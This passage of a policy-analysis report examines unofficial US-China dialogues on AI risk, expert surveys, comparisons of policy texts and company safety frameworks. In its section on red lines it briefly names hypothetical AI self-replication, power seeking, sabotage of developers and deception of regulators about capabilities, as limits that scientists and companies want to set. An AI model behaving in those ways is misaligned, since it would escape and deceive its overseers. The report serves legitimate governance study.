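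When Shanahan arrived around 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. This work closely matches a draft code from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation organisation that brought together academics and former officials from China, the United States and elsewhere. Some participants had backgrounds in the military, intelligence or weapons design.

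In Thailand the Americans wanted to finish standards for testing military AI. Seven months later a group that included American and Chinese experts completed a paper on the same subject, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). It too lists former military and intelligence officials among those who attended earlier meetings. The code, the Thai meeting and the paper probably belong to one series, though none of the three accounts links them.

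These are the clearest signs of intelligence participation in any of the dialogues. But the participants are unnamed former officials, and a background in intelligence could mean a career running agents or two years of reading reports, so outsiders cannot judge how senior they were.

A serving official may have attended. The unnamed American recalled a "Chinese official" who proposed a 75% safety level for AI weapons and, perhaps joking, said an accident would mean one dead American. If this person was a serving official, the meeting was Track 1.5. But the word "official" is weak evidence, because DefenseScoop also calls the retired American "the official".

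### Contacts with the PLA's own scholars

Foreigners do meet staff of the PLA Academy of Military Sciences, the army's leading research institution. After the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its annual security dialogue in Guizhou in October 2025, the American participants went to Beijing and met representatives of the academy, along with a senior vice foreign minister and a party official.

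The military contact took place in Guizhou, where the published agenda covered military relations, Taiwan and cybersecurity, among other subjects, but not AI. Those talks were off the record, so someone may still have raised AI with the academy. Six days after that dialogue ended, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations opened a separate one in Beijing on the digital economy, which did discuss AI.

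CISS brings the two together more directly, mostly among Chinese participants. Scholars from the National Defense University joined its January 2026 forum on AI and security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026) reports that experts from the Academy of Military Sciences attended a July seminar on military AI, where the director of the UN's disarmament research institute spoke.

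Both meetings also included scholars from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts have long linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its researchers may write for intelligence officers, though they aren't necessarily officers themselves.

| Dialogue | Serving officers or intelligence staff | Retired officers and former defence or intelligence officials | Military-academy scholars |
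|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, first four lists | None listed | None visible from current posts | None listed |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | None named | Kahl, Hamilton | Zhang Ling, formerly of the National Defense University |
| Thailand series | None named | Shanahan, an unnamed American and other former officials | None named |
| National Committee, October 2025 security dialogue | None named | Former officials, unnamed | Academy of Military Sciences, in Beijing afterwards |

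The table can't rule out that serving officers took part. Nearly 40 members attended the Munich round in February 2025, but CISS's account names only ten people. Some delegates become known only when they publish, as Sisson did with *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Other series are even less transparent, such as one on AI and nuclear stability supported by CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation.

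Intelligence services may also attend without saying so. The unnamed American in the Thailand series said he was sure every meeting included "somebody whose job it is to collect information on us". He didn't mind, because that person's report would carry the group's ideas to the Chinese government faster. His suspicion is unconfirmed but plausible, and it means that a dialogue that lists no intelligence officers could still have the fastest route to an intelligence service.

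### The complaint about too many security people

Critics of IDAIS say that it lacks people from the security world. Xu and Sun made the opposite complaint about US–China AI dialogues in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, published in June 2024 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. They wrote that most participants in recent years were foreign-policy and military professionals, with very few technical experts or people from industry. They feared that such groups would focus on geopolitics and neglect the technical side of safety.

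Xu and Sun give no names or numbers, so readers can't check the claim from the article. But Sun has first-hand knowledge of such talks. A version of the article, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* by Xu and Sun (2024), identifies him as a fellow at CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings dialogue.

The February 2025 round partly addresses the complaint. Michael Sellitto, who directs geopolitics and security policy at Anthropic, chaired a session on ranking AI risks, and Hamilton knows how to test AI in aircraft. But Sellitto works on policy, and most of the other people named are foreign-policy specialists or former officials. Tsinghua CISS names no one from a Chinese AI company. The American side has therefore gained some industry knowledge, but the dialogue probably still includes too few people who build AI systems.

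The scientists' meetings include eminent computer scientists but no visible soldiers, while the security meetings include former defence officials but few computer scientists. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats talks on military AI and unofficial talks with technical experts as two separate opportunities. Dividing the talks this way can work as long as someone passes ideas between the groups.

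At least two people take part in both sets of dialogues, and both are Chinese. Fu Ying has signed an IDAIS statement and helped found the Brookings dialogue. Xue Lan, another IDAIS signer, sits on CISS's academic committee and spoke about China's AI sector at a dinner during the February 2025 round. No American has an equally visible role in both sets. Anthropic has had employees in each, Sam Bowman as an IDAIS signer and Sellitto in the other, but Bowman is a researcher, and no public evidence shows that the two pass on what they hear.

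Defence specialists now discuss the scientists' central worry, but with few of the scientists present. Hamilton's session in Munich compared more than 20 terms, including catastrophic and existential risk. A year later, more than 40 members discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

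They don't all share it, either. In the January 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese delegate, said he didn't believe current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Xiao said the question was fiercely debated within China. The claim that participants were already convinced before they came therefore describes this group poorly.

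### Why serving officers stay away

Guest and colleagues' advice to spend little time on military topics may explain why officers are missing from scientists' meetings, but it can't explain why they are also missing from the security dialogues, where weapons are often discussed.

Secrecy is a better explanation there. An officer can't tell a rival how their navy uses AI, and a scholar can explain published policy just as well. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advises the two governments to deepen their agreement on general principles before rushing into detailed military talks. He thinks nuclear weapons and similar systems are too sensitive for much openness soon. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, likewise expected agreement to be easier on social questions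 than on military ones.

American law is a further obstacle. Since 1999 Congress has barred the Pentagon from contacts with the PLA that would create a security risk by exposing information on certain subjects, including nuclear operations and surveillance. The law applies to the department's own exchanges, so it doesn't stop retired generals from attending a dialogue, though they must still protect the secrets they learned in service.

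Relations between the two armed forces also sometimes break down. China cut off several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the governments had agreed to resume direct military talks, and suggests that defence departments might join later talks on AI.

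The Pentagon twice asked to put AI risk on the agenda of official talks with the PLA, and the PLA refused both times, according to a 2022 CSIS article by Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Joint AI Center. Zhou Bo and Fu Ying had meanwhile published articles in favour of such a dialogue.

This is the best evidence in the military field for claim C, that unofficial agreement can make governments look closer than they are. Anyone who took Zhou's article as a sign of the PLA's position would have been wrong. Allen thought China was already winning praise for its public calls for dialogue, so it had little reason to accept the drawbacks of a real one. His account comes from one side and is four years old. PLA scholars now discuss military AI at Tsinghua, but in seminars rather than official negotiations.

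Organizers also have a reason to exclude serving officers. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" over what such talks produce. Including an active-duty colonel would weaken that deniability. If the colonel proposed a limit on AI in submarines, the other side would wonder whether this was an official offer, and the colonel's superiors would have to disown or defend the idea.

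### The questions that suffer

The dialogues do not produce an exact account of how armed forces use the most capable AI models. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary compares definitions that government agencies in each country had already published. This comparison is useful because, as Shanahan recalled, the two sides of his own dialogue talked past each other about autonomous weapons. But it works only where both countries have published something to compare, and Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the dialogue was still waiting for equivalents from China.

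Cyber operations are even harder to discuss. American officials accuse China of planting malware in transport, power and water systems, and the people who could confirm or explain such an operation don't come to these meetings under their own titles. Participants can talk about terrorists who use AI to attack a hospital, because neither government has to admit anything. Lu warned that in earlier talks on cyberspace, the two sides spent years on rules for responsible states but, without a technical way to check behaviour, ended up accusing each other of breaking them.

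The Thailand group has done the most work on a third question, what each side would disclose after an accident. In one of its exercises, an invented country's AI weapon accidentally kills a pilot from another country. The participants quickly saw that in a tense moment the pilot's government wouldn't believe it was a mistake. To be believed, the first country would have to show how it had built and tested the weapon, which an army would want to keep secret.

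The unnamed American doubted that China or the United States would let the other's accident investigators examine one of its weapons, so his group worked on standards that each country could apply to its own investigations. The December 2024 paper suggests that governments consider such standards for "high consequence incidents" and recommends that states publish some of their testing methods. Even if former officials draft the rules, only the armed forces can say which records they would hand over.

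Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing official channel for incidents. They draw on existing U.S.-China talks on military safety at sea, and think such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Such a channel would need serving officers, who are missing from the unofficial dialogues.

### What retired officers can do instead

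Defenders of the security dialogues reply that people who have left office are the right people to send because they understand military thinking but don't have to defend current policy. The Thailand exercise depended on participants conceding that their own side's weapon might kill someone by mistake, which a serving officer would find hard to do.

They can also reach decision-makers. Before the Thai meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to do so again afterwards. The unnamed participant described going to old colleagues to "basically debrief over a beer". Edelman adds that serving officials lack the time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study and rely on outsiders for that work.

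The meetings at the Pentagon are important evidence against claim B because they were part of an organised routine and didn't depend on chance friendships. They show that participants had access, but not that anyone in the department took their advice. The contacts are also becoming outdated, since Shanahan left the Pentagon around 2020, before today's models existed, and Kahl's colleagues were mostly in an administration that has since lost power.

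The route is less visible on the Chinese side. The unnamed American could say only that he hoped his counterparts did the same. The Tsinghua seminars suggest that some do, since PLA scholars discussed military AI and non-state actors there in January 2026, a month before the Munich round took up some of the same subjects. But these scholars work at academies that do research and teaching, and nobody has shown that their views reach a commander.

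Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), from a parallel series with European experts, recommends inviting representatives of defence institutions as observers, a modest step towards closing the gap. Observers can listen without committing their militaries to anything, so governments would keep most of their deniability. CISS says it already does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries but doesn't mention the defence ministry, so an observer from there might be a new connection for CISS.

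## Whether agreement in the room matches opinion outside it

The PLA's refusals to discuss AI risk support the claim that unofficial consensus can make governments look closer to agreement than they are, but these refusals concern only one army. A broader test is to compare the scientists' statements with the opinions of other AI researchers, the two countries' policy texts and the first official US–China talks on AI.

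### What other AI researchers believe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the hacking incidents of 2026.

The project emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio. About 10% answered, and 1,580 remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. In the previous round, in 2023, AI Impacts received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

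On one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

Estimates varied widely around the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, among the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%. No short text could represent such a wide range of views.

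The survey's low response rate could make researchers look more worried than they are. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. A selection effect that strong seems unlikely, because the survey's name refers to progress in AI, not danger, but nobody knows what the 90% who didn't respond think. The survey may also miss some informed opinion, because researchers at frontier companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented in the sample.

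Critics also object to the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that in 2023 everyone who finished the survey had to answer two questions about such outcomes, drawn from four versions. The median was 5% for most versions and 10% for one. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one odd phrase produced the result, but all four versions still bring up catastrophe.

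The survey's results show how much wording can matter. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098. An exact percentage for extinction therefore deserves little trust, but the finding that about half of the respondents see a serious risk would be hard to dismiss.

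### Where the signers fall

Most of the 58 people who signed the first four IDAIS statements can't be placed in this distribution, because signing a joint statement doesn't involve giving a probability. Hinton can be placed roughly. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

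That matches the survey's median, but Hinton's claim was stronger because the survey question had no deadline and also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. His answer to the survey question would presumably be higher, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his estimate of an AI catastrophe at about 50%. That would place him among the 26% of respondents who gave at least 25%, so he is more worried than most of his colleagues, though a substantial minority is as worried or nearly so. Bengio has compared the present course to Russian roulette, but that is too loose to convert into a number.

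In the invented field used earlier to illustrate selection, 40% of experts were worried. Among real survey respondents, the share is about half, if "worried" means putting the risk at 10% or more. The signers' belief that the danger is real is therefore not a fringe view.

Dialogue participants may be less typical in how high they rank extreme risk. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results don't conflict, because someone can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human control and still worry more often about deepfakes. But a dialogue devoted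 to extreme risk has an agenda that few researchers would have written unprompted.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. For the next five years, 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it does now, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if the pace stayed the same. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In 2016, 47% of respondents to a similar survey wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and that had risen to 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). IDAIS signers who call for more safety research therefore share the view of a large majority of the researchers surveyed, but the surveys don't show similar support for delay.

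Opinion may have changed since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which nearly 40% of researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. But the poll had only 103 respondents. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be more than nine percentage points, so the difference from 34% could be chance.

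### Why experts disagree

Unequal knowledge may explain part of the spread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about the subject were also the least concerned. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field divides the experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

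This may mean that more researchers would agree with the IDAIS signers if they read more, which the signers could take as good news. It may also mean that researchers who already find the danger far-fetched see little reason to study it. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by giving the main arguments to randomly chosen colleagues and asking for their estimates again some months later.

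How to read a joint statement depends on whether exposure to the arguments makes people worried or worried people seek out the arguments. If exposure creates worry, doubters who joined a dialogue would tend to become worried too, so their absence from the list of signatories would matter less. If worry comes first, inviting doubters would produce a weaker statement or none. Knowing the arguments clearly isn't the whole explanation, because Yann LeCun has debated them for years and still puts the risk at about zero.

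### The missing Chinese comparison

The largest weakness of this evidence for a claim about Beijing and Washington is that the headline figures pool researchers from every country. They can't show whether Chinese researchers are as worried as American ones.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed specialists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. It also had few participants in Asia, with 17 of the 211 who gave a region. IDAIS had a larger share from the region, with 25 of 58 signers from organisations in mainland China.

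Like a dialogue, the Delphi panel also drew on people already working on the subject, and nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, almost certainly the same panel, saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years unless developers add safeguards. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing a million people. The panel and the IDAIS signers agree, but both groups consist mostly of people who took up the subject because it worried them.

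### Policy texts from both countries

Policy documents come closer than surveys of researchers to showing what governments think. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 of them, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected the texts in April 2024, a month after the scientists met in Beijing, and read them in the original languages. Siddiqui worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so the project came from people with an interest in finding common ground.

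The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they addressed, which produced 430 quotations. They then graded the overlap on each subject as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" if most of it diverged. Two of them graded each subject separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers didn't calculate how often two readers would label the same passage the same way, so it is hard to tell how much the grades depend on who did the reading.

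Overlap was strong on two risks, that systems are unreliable and that users can't find out how they work. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of interested parties, though few governments would oppose either. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. Overlap was also weak on legal liability, risk assessment and the disclosure of information as methods of governance.

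The subjects closest to the IDAIS statements, which were model registration, outside audits and dangerous capabilities, all had moderate overlap. On dangerous capabilities, the Chinese texts included some concern about systems that copy themselves or escape human control, but the American texts covered these far more. The scientists had put both among their red lines in March 2024, so they went further than the Chinese texts.

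### What similar wording can hide

A grade of "moderate" can cover two quite different policies under one name.

| Shared term | In the US texts | In the Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developers report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers file algorithms that could mobilise the public, with security assessments |
| Outside audit | Companies promise independent testing as a good in itself | An outside tester is an option for companies that can't do the work themselves |
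| Dangerous chemistry | Does AI help someone build a weapon more than the internet already does? | Does the system produce forbidden content? |
| Adversarial testing | Mainly for the most powerful general models | For AI systems of all kinds |

Because of the difference over chemistry, two governments could both announce that they test for chemical danger and mean different things. A Chinese state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. A model might refuse any question that names a nerve agent but help a user who asks about each step of the synthesis in innocent terms. It could then pass a test for forbidden content and fail a test of whether it helps build a weapon.

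The academy later renamed its category to include the words "bottom lines" and "red lines". The name alone doesn't show that the scientists' list influenced the academy, because "red lines" is a common expression in Chinese politics. Official interest has also declined at least once. A standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the passage in a later draft.

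The comparison may also be only partly between states. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor has since rescinded. Only 82 of the 241 Chinese quotations came from party or state bodies, while 115 came from companies. An apparent agreement between the United States and China may therefore be one between the Biden administration and Alibaba or Tencent. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that company texts don't fully represent national policy, but argue that large firms help shape it.

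On the other hand, they left out international declarations and used texts written mainly for readers at home. This was a good choice, because a government has less reason to sound agreeable in its own regulations than at a summit. Their results count against the strongest version of claim C, that the scientists' consensus has no counterpart in official thinking. The two governments shared some worries in the spring of 2024, though mostly about ordinary AI failures and less about the extreme ones that concerned the scientists.

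### From Beijing to Geneva in two months

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, about nine weeks after the scientists agreed on their red lines.

- The American delegation was led by Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology.
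- The Chinese delegation was led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

The Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 Geopolitechs article by a participant in Track II talks. Many on the American side were unhappy with the meeting. Some complained privately that the Chinese had sent too many diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion never seriously dealt with the risks of the most advanced models. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and didn't invite China.

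This is the best single piece of evidence for claim C in the public record of civilian talks. In the governments' talks, officials discussed what each country was doing to the other, although a reader who took the March Beijing statement as a preview would have expected them to discuss absolute limits on what AI systems may do. The scientists' list did not settle who may buy advanced chips, which was the issue the Chinese government wanted to discuss.

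A single first round of official talks is a poor guide to what governments would eventually accept. Delegations often open with complaints that they expect to trade for something later. The criticism of the Chinese delegation is also secondhand and comes from the American side, and a Chinese official might say that the Americans came to lecture. A government can also share the other side's fear and still refuse to discuss it while that side is cutting off its supply of chips.

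The wider record that year was mixed. China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, then did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in May. In November, Xi and Biden agreed that people must keep control over nuclear weapons, which Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes as a clear red line. The agreement was much narrower than the scientists' list, but both presidents had accepted a limit on AI, six months after the Geneva meeting went badly. The two governments were further apart than the scientists' consensus suggested, though not on every point, and they agreed to start regular talks again in 2026.

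### What participants say about the room

People who have sat in Track II meetings describe much more disagreement than any joint statement shows.

The Geopolitechs article reports a striking difference in how the two sides understand "AI safety". It describes Chinese policymakers and industry people as still mostly concerned with practical matters such as American chip controls, filing models with regulators, content rules, and copyright in training data. The Americans talk mainly about catastrophic risk and future systems that deceive people or escape control. Some have proposed that both countries build a switch into advanced models so that people could always shut them down.

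The two sides also argue about who has the right to lead the discussion. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States, which has no general federal law on AI, should set the terms for a country where several agencies already regulate AI. American participants answer that California has its own law on advanced models and that existing consumer and cybersecurity rules apply to AI. Others in China suspect that Washington proposes limits when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. These disputes show that participants weren't selected for agreeing with one another.

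Others emphasise what the two sides share. Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns about the future trajectory of AI development". Samm Sacks also got an impression of shared concern from her talks in China.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because two people can both fear where AI is heading and still disagree about what to discuss first. Sun's essay lists loss of control among the dangers the two countries share, alongside chatbots that make things up, deepfakes and unemployment. An American who read only the item on loss of control would see Sun as an ally and miss that his full list reflects a different idea of the subject.

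The two writers also had different reasons for writing. Xiao published her essay before President Trump's visit to Beijing to argue for cooperation on AI safety, and her centre has an interest in showing that its talks work. The Geopolitechs article describes quarrels more openly but gives no names or numbers, and it doesn't make clear whether the Chinese priorities it describes are those of people in the meetings or of officials and companies outside them. Outsiders can't check either account against a transcript.

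Disagreement also does not always follow nationality. In the same Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying uses LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to illustrate the dispute over whether large models can lead to artificial general intelligence. Neither man is Chinese. A dialogue could be balanced between the two countries and still leave out one side of that dispute.

Testimony is most useful for revealing objections that a published consensus leaves out. The scientists' Shanghai call for internationally verified red lines would face one such objection. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that joint testing would let foreigners gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and they would probably reject any inspection of a model's inner workings. But without inspection, neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping its promise. An expert with these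 concerns could agree with the scientists about the danger and still advise Beijing to reject the means of enforcing a limit.

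## Whether companies follow scientists' red lines

AI companies could follow the scientists' red lines without waiting for Beijing and Washington to agree on inspections. If they do, the scientists have some influence over the people who build AI systems, whatever governments think. The March 2024 list from Beijing is the best one to check companies against, because it is short and names specific dangers.

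### The five lines and who signed them

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists ruled out five things:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes making new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: actions by a system "to unduly increase its power and influence".
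- Assisting weapon development: a system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or any breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: a system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: a system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" of doing any of the above.

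Someone would have to decide what counts as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". The signers knew this and asked for ways to measure the lines to be developed before there was a real risk of crossing them.

The red lines also differ in what they restrict. The cyber line forbids the ability itself, so even a securely contained model could cross it. The weapons line concerns what people can do with the model's help, so a model that reliably refuses to help them might stay within it. The first line allows self-improvement if people both approve it and assist, so a model could do most of the work on its successor as long as engineers approved the work and took some part in it.

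Four people from companies signed the statement in Beijing: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Edward Tian, chairman of the software group AsiaInfo. All four firms are Chinese, and nobody with a listed post at an American AI company signed. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, heard the scientists present the list the next day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but his name isn't on the statement.

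Zhang also signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until it can be built safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight developers, and he is the only one of their leaders who signed. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also signed. The institute was grading companies on support for its own campaign, but anyone can check the names.

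### What companies have promised

A red line can bind a company in three ways. A law can forbid the company to cross it and set penalties for doing so. The company can promise not to cross it, in a document that it can later rewrite. Or the company can avoid crossing it in practice, whatever its documents contain.

Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu, made voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is "intolerable" and publish them in a safety framework. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The thresholds resemble red lines, but each company chooses its own, and the text includes none of the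 scientists' five red lines from Beijing.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and define "realistic safety risk baselines". The promise closest to the scientists' red lines was to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, but it set no limit.

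Scott Singer (2025) compared the two sets of commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and believes, based on their shared language, that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. But the Chinese companies left out thresholds that a model must not cross, which Singer considers the core of the Seoul commitments. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and to avoid repeating its earlier crackdown on technology firms.

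The industry's promises in the December text include no red line, which is a bad sign for the scientists' influence. Three of the companies that signed the text, Zhipu, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, each had a senior person who had signed the red lines or heard the scientists present them nine months earlier.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is much more specific. It sets out four thresholds:

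- help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of those kinds;
- heavy reliance on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their developers' work;
- the automation of AI research.

| Red line | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese companies, December 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | None | None | Partial: automated research, but not self-copying |
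| Power seeking | None | Research on "uncontrollable elements" only | Partial: sabotage by misaligned systems |
| Weapons of mass destruction | None | None | Close: chemical and biological, but not nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | None | None | None |
| Deception | None | None | Partial: evidence that models don't tend to deceive |

Even Anthropic's weapons thresholds, which closely match the scientists' line, differ from it because the company can still build a model that crosses one. Crossing a threshold calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and checks on who may use the model without those filters.

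The threshold for automated research is also very high, so a company could hand much of its research to AI before reaching it. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had probably doubled the pace of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

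Other developers cover some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and treats autonomous replication as a subject for further research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and manipulation, and also addresses models that might undermine human control.

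The closest Chinese counterpart is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It uses "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory was a partner in the scientists' Shanghai meeting that month, so the dialogue may have had some influence on the framework. But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute and faces less commercial pressure than Alibaba or DeepSeek.

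None of the three documents in the table cites the Beijing statement, but the World Economic Forum (2025) referred to it when proposing "behavioural red lines" for AI, so the list has reached people who advise business.

Anthropic's history also makes it hard to credit the scientists with the overlap. The company had a threshold for autonomous replication in September 2023, six months before the scientists adopted their red line in Beijing. In October 2024, seven months after the Beijing meeting, it replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It made the change because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required stricter protection.

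### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed that pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it said, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful research on the best models. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the promise lasts only as long as it has a significant lead. In the second, all its close competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must at least match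 them.

Those conditions don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but that isn't a commitment, because any company can do the same.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and he welcomed the new public risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any existing safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such company promises worthless.

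The critics are right that a pledge is worth little if the company can withdraw it when keeping it would hurt the business. But Anthropic's reasoning also supports the scientists' case for common rules. A company that can't stop alone might be able to stop if a regulator stopped its rivals too, and Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally judge the safety of all frontier developers.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the risks of its models are acceptable. The scientists' *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, instead asked developers to prove to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting.

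### A model rated Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI said the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

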